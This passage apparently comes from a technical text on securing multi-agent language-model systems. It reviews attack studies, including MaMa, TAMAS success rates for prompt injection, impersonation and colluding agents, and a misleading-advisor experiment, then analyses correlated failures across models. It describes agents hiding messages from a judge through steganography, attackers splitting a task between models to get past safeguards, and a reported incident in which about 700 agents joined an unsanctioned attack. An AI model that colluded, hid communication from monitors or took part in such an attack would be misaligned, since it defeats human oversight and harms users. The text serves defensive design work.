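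One language model proposes a design, and a second proposes 25 attacks on it, one after another, learning from the strongest so far. The program runs each attack, and a judge model rates the safety of the episode from 1 to 5. The first model then revises the design using the five strongest attacks. In most experiments, the attacker controls one agent.

The initial systems already gave agents only the tools they needed and filtered tool use. Nöther and colleagues report these safety ratings, each an average over the five worst episodes or strongest attacks found:

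| Task | Initial design, no attack | Initial design, attacked | MaMa design, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

One compromised agent was enough to make the initial code-generation system write and run a program that deleted all the user's files. The improved designs often require three agents for a risky action, one to request it, one to prepare it and one to approve it. The deployment tool in the example above uses a similar idea.

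These ratings are strong evidence that the new designs are better, but they don't show that robustness holds for all attacks. The search tries only 25 of an enormous number of possible attacks, and averaging the five strongest hides the worst one. When the experimenters used a different language model as the attacker, the rating of the code-generation design fell from 4.63 to 4.00, so the first attacker had probably missed stronger attacks. The ratings can also understate robustness, because the published algorithm runs each attack once and a low rating may reflect an unlucky episode.

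The judge's ratings are also uncertain. On 50 randomly chosen episodes, their agreement with human ratings was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Random episodes may not resemble those in which an attacker is trying to look harmless. A single rating for a whole episode can also hide differences that a temporal formula captures. In some MaMa designs, agents that notice spam send the recipients an apology, which satisfies G(spam → F apology) but violates G ¬spam.

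In a separate test, the attacker had to make a particular agent perform a particular action, and a fixed rule, rather than a judge, determined whether it did. MaMa's designs reduced the attacker's success rate from 56 to 17 percent in travel planning, from 39 to 15 percent for the personal assistant, from 9 to 5 percent for financial articles and from 47 to 25 percent in code generation. All four designs therefore violate a requirement that such attacks never succeed. Whether they meet a requirement that attacks succeed at most 30 percent of the time remains open, for the reasons given in the section on checking trained policies.

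Most designs that MaMa produced to withstand one compromised agent remained safe with up to three. Designing for more than one can lower quality. The personal assistant's quality rating fell from 3.4 to 1.5 when the experimenters designed it to withstand three compromised agents instead of one.

### Six scripted attacks

MaMa's attacker adapts to each design, whereas *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds. It treats the system as a function of the user's query, the observations from tools, and the agents' tools and system messages, and defines each attack by which of these inputs it changes.

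The benchmark covers five fields of work, including law and healthcare, each with a team of four agents. It has ten cases for each attack in each field, 300 in total, and 100 harmless tasks. Most attacks aim to cause a specific malicious tool call. A language model judges the logs, and a program checks which tools the agents called. The table shows the average success rates, in percent, over ten language models for three ways of organising the team. In the first, a central agent assigns the work. In the second, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and in the third, each agent chooses who goes next.

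| Attack | What the attacker changes | Central | Fixed order | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | the query, by adding an instruction | 82 | 79 | 68 |
| Impersonation | the query, by invoking an authority | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| Indirect injection | what the tools return | 27 | 56 | 52 |
| Byzantine agent | one system message | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| Contradicting agents | two system messages | 10 | 23 | 14 |
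| Colluding agents | system messages of a coalition | 4 | 13 | 3 |

The two most successful attacks come in through the user's query and don't compromise any agent, so a formula that quantifies only over malicious agents would not cover them. The designer can cover them by treating whoever writes the query as another co-agent.

The low success rates for colluding agents are misleading. A larger coalition is never weaker than a smaller one with the same goal, but TAMAS tests particular scripts with different goals, and in several cases of collusion one agent did its part while the other failed. Agents rarely refused outright. Nearly all the failed collusion attacks were classified as unsuccessful attempts at the malicious task, so more capable agents might succeed.

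The benchmark's combined score is the harmonic mean of safety under attack and success on the harmless tasks. Like MaMa's objective, it doesn't measure whether the user's task still gets done during an attack. The models, which include GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### Bad advice with a known right answer

If a task has a known answer, it is possible to determine exactly whether advice about it is misleading. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026) used such tasks in a study at Hamburg University of Technology. In the main task, a leader agent has to calculate the pressure loss of water flowing through a pipe, which depends on a friction factor. At the flow speed in the task, this factor is 64/Re, where Re is the Reynolds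 number, which describes the flow. An advisor agent insists that the factor is always 25/Re, which gives a pressure loss of 0.125 pascals instead of the correct 0.32.

The leader and the advisor both run on the small model GPT-4o mini and talk for up to five rounds. The leader's instructions include a warning about misleading advice, and it has to reconsider its answer before making it final. The leader adopted the wrong answer in 43 percent of 30 runs, rejected it in 47 percent and reached no decision in the rest. Without the warning, it adopted the wrong answer in every run.

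A specification should require the leader to give the right answer, since a leader can reject the advisor's error and still make its own. Wiesmeier and colleagues report in their supplement that 12 of the 14 answers that rejected the advice were right. With the stronger model GPT-4o, the leader never adopted the advisor's answer but answered correctly only 62 percent of the time.

The speaking order also mattered. With one supportive and one misleading advisor, the leader was never misled when the supportive one spoke first. When the misleading one spoke first, Wiesmeier and colleagues report that the leader was misled 30 percent of the time in one comparison and 46.7 percent in another. An attacker who sees a fixed order will compromise the first speaker. If the attacker has to choose an advisor before a program draws the order at random, the expected rate halves, to 15 percent using the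 lower figure. The coin gives the controller the same advantage in the two-gate game.

Teams with only supportive advisors did worse than some mixed teams. Wiesmeier and colleagues suggest that because the leader was still warned about bad advice, it kept looking for a misleading advisor that wasn't there, so more discussions ended without a decision.

Two stronger models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, were never misled in the main task. However, zero in 30 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 12 percent, and the result applies only to this advisor's strategy.

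### Attacks that these experiments leave out

The three experiments change prompts, tool outputs or system messages. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) reviews a wider range of threats, several of which affect how a designer should write the formula.

Agents can hide messages in ordinary text, a technique called steganography. If they share a secret key, the text can be statistically indistinguishable from innocent text, so no judge can detect the messages by reading the log. This is another reason to treat a coalition as one agent, even if the communication graph doesn't connect its members.

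An attacker can also divide a task between models that are each fairly safe alone. Schroeder de Witt describes an experiment in which Jones and colleagues used two models to generate vulnerable code. Claude 3 Opus, which is capable and has strict safeguards, and a weaker Llama 2 model without working safeguards each succeeded less than 3 percent of the time alone. Together they succeeded 43 percent of the time, a risk that testing each model separately would have missed.

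Some attacks can spread when a compromised agent sends a message that makes its recipient pass on the same harmful instructions. In the deployment example, a malicious coder might take over the planner and the reviewer in this way. The log would then contain two approvals from agents with their original system messages, and the exact formula would be true, even though neither approval could be trusted. Bounding the number of agents that are malicious at the start therefore does not limit how many act maliciously later.

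Harmful behaviour can even emerge from the interaction of agents that nobody has compromised. The original system messages then don't guarantee an honest baseline.

### Agents that fail together

Designers often justify a small bound *t* on the number of malicious agents by assuming that agents fail independently. If each of ten agents independently has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the probability that more than three are compromised is 0.001. If all ten are copies of one model and a single prompt works on all of them or none, the probability is 0.05, about fifty times higher. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns of this case and adds that the resulting agreement between agents can look like a sign of reliability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an incident in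 which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another joined a single unsanctioned attack.

Honest mistakes show how far copies are from being independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation ρ between agents' errors on forecasting questions. It was 0.68 for agents running on the same model and 0.40 for agents on different models. If *N* agents are equally accurate and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

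N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2. A market of ten honest copies answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly, no better than the 70.2 percent of a single agent.

For the deployment tool, suppose the planner and the reviewer each miss a given backdoor with probability *p* = 0.1. Both miss it with probability

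p² + ρp(1 − p)

This is 1 percent if their errors are independent, 4.6 percent with ρ = 0.40 and 7.1 percent with ρ = 0.68. Correlations may differ between code review and forecasting, but there is evidence of a similar problem with code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

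Using models from different companies may do little to keep agents from failing together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among models from the same company, which is a reason to mix providers. But it also found that they are more correlated among larger models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which simulated financial markets, found that sharing a provider did not predict the harmful correlation. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Replacing weak agents with strong ones may make each agent harder to mislead, as in the Hamburg study, but may also make the remaining failures more likely to coincide. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly the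 models behave instead of counting providers.

Correlated mistakes are not the same as correlated compromise. An attacker who steals the password to one agent's account gains nothing against another copy of the same model with a different password. But agents on different models can fall together if they read the same poisoned document. A designer should therefore replace the condition |T| ≤ t with a list 𝒞 of coalitions that a single cause could produce:

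∃ design. ∀T ∈ 𝒞. ∀m_T. the requirement holds

In the deployment example, suppose the planner and the reviewer run on one model and the coder on another. The list then has to include the coalition of planner and reviewer, which can approve anything. If the planner shares a model with the coder instead, the list has to include their coalition, but the reviewer's approval still protects the system from unapproved code. If all three agents run on the same model, the list has to include the coalition of all three. No approval rule among them can help, so one approval has to come from outside the group, for example from a person.
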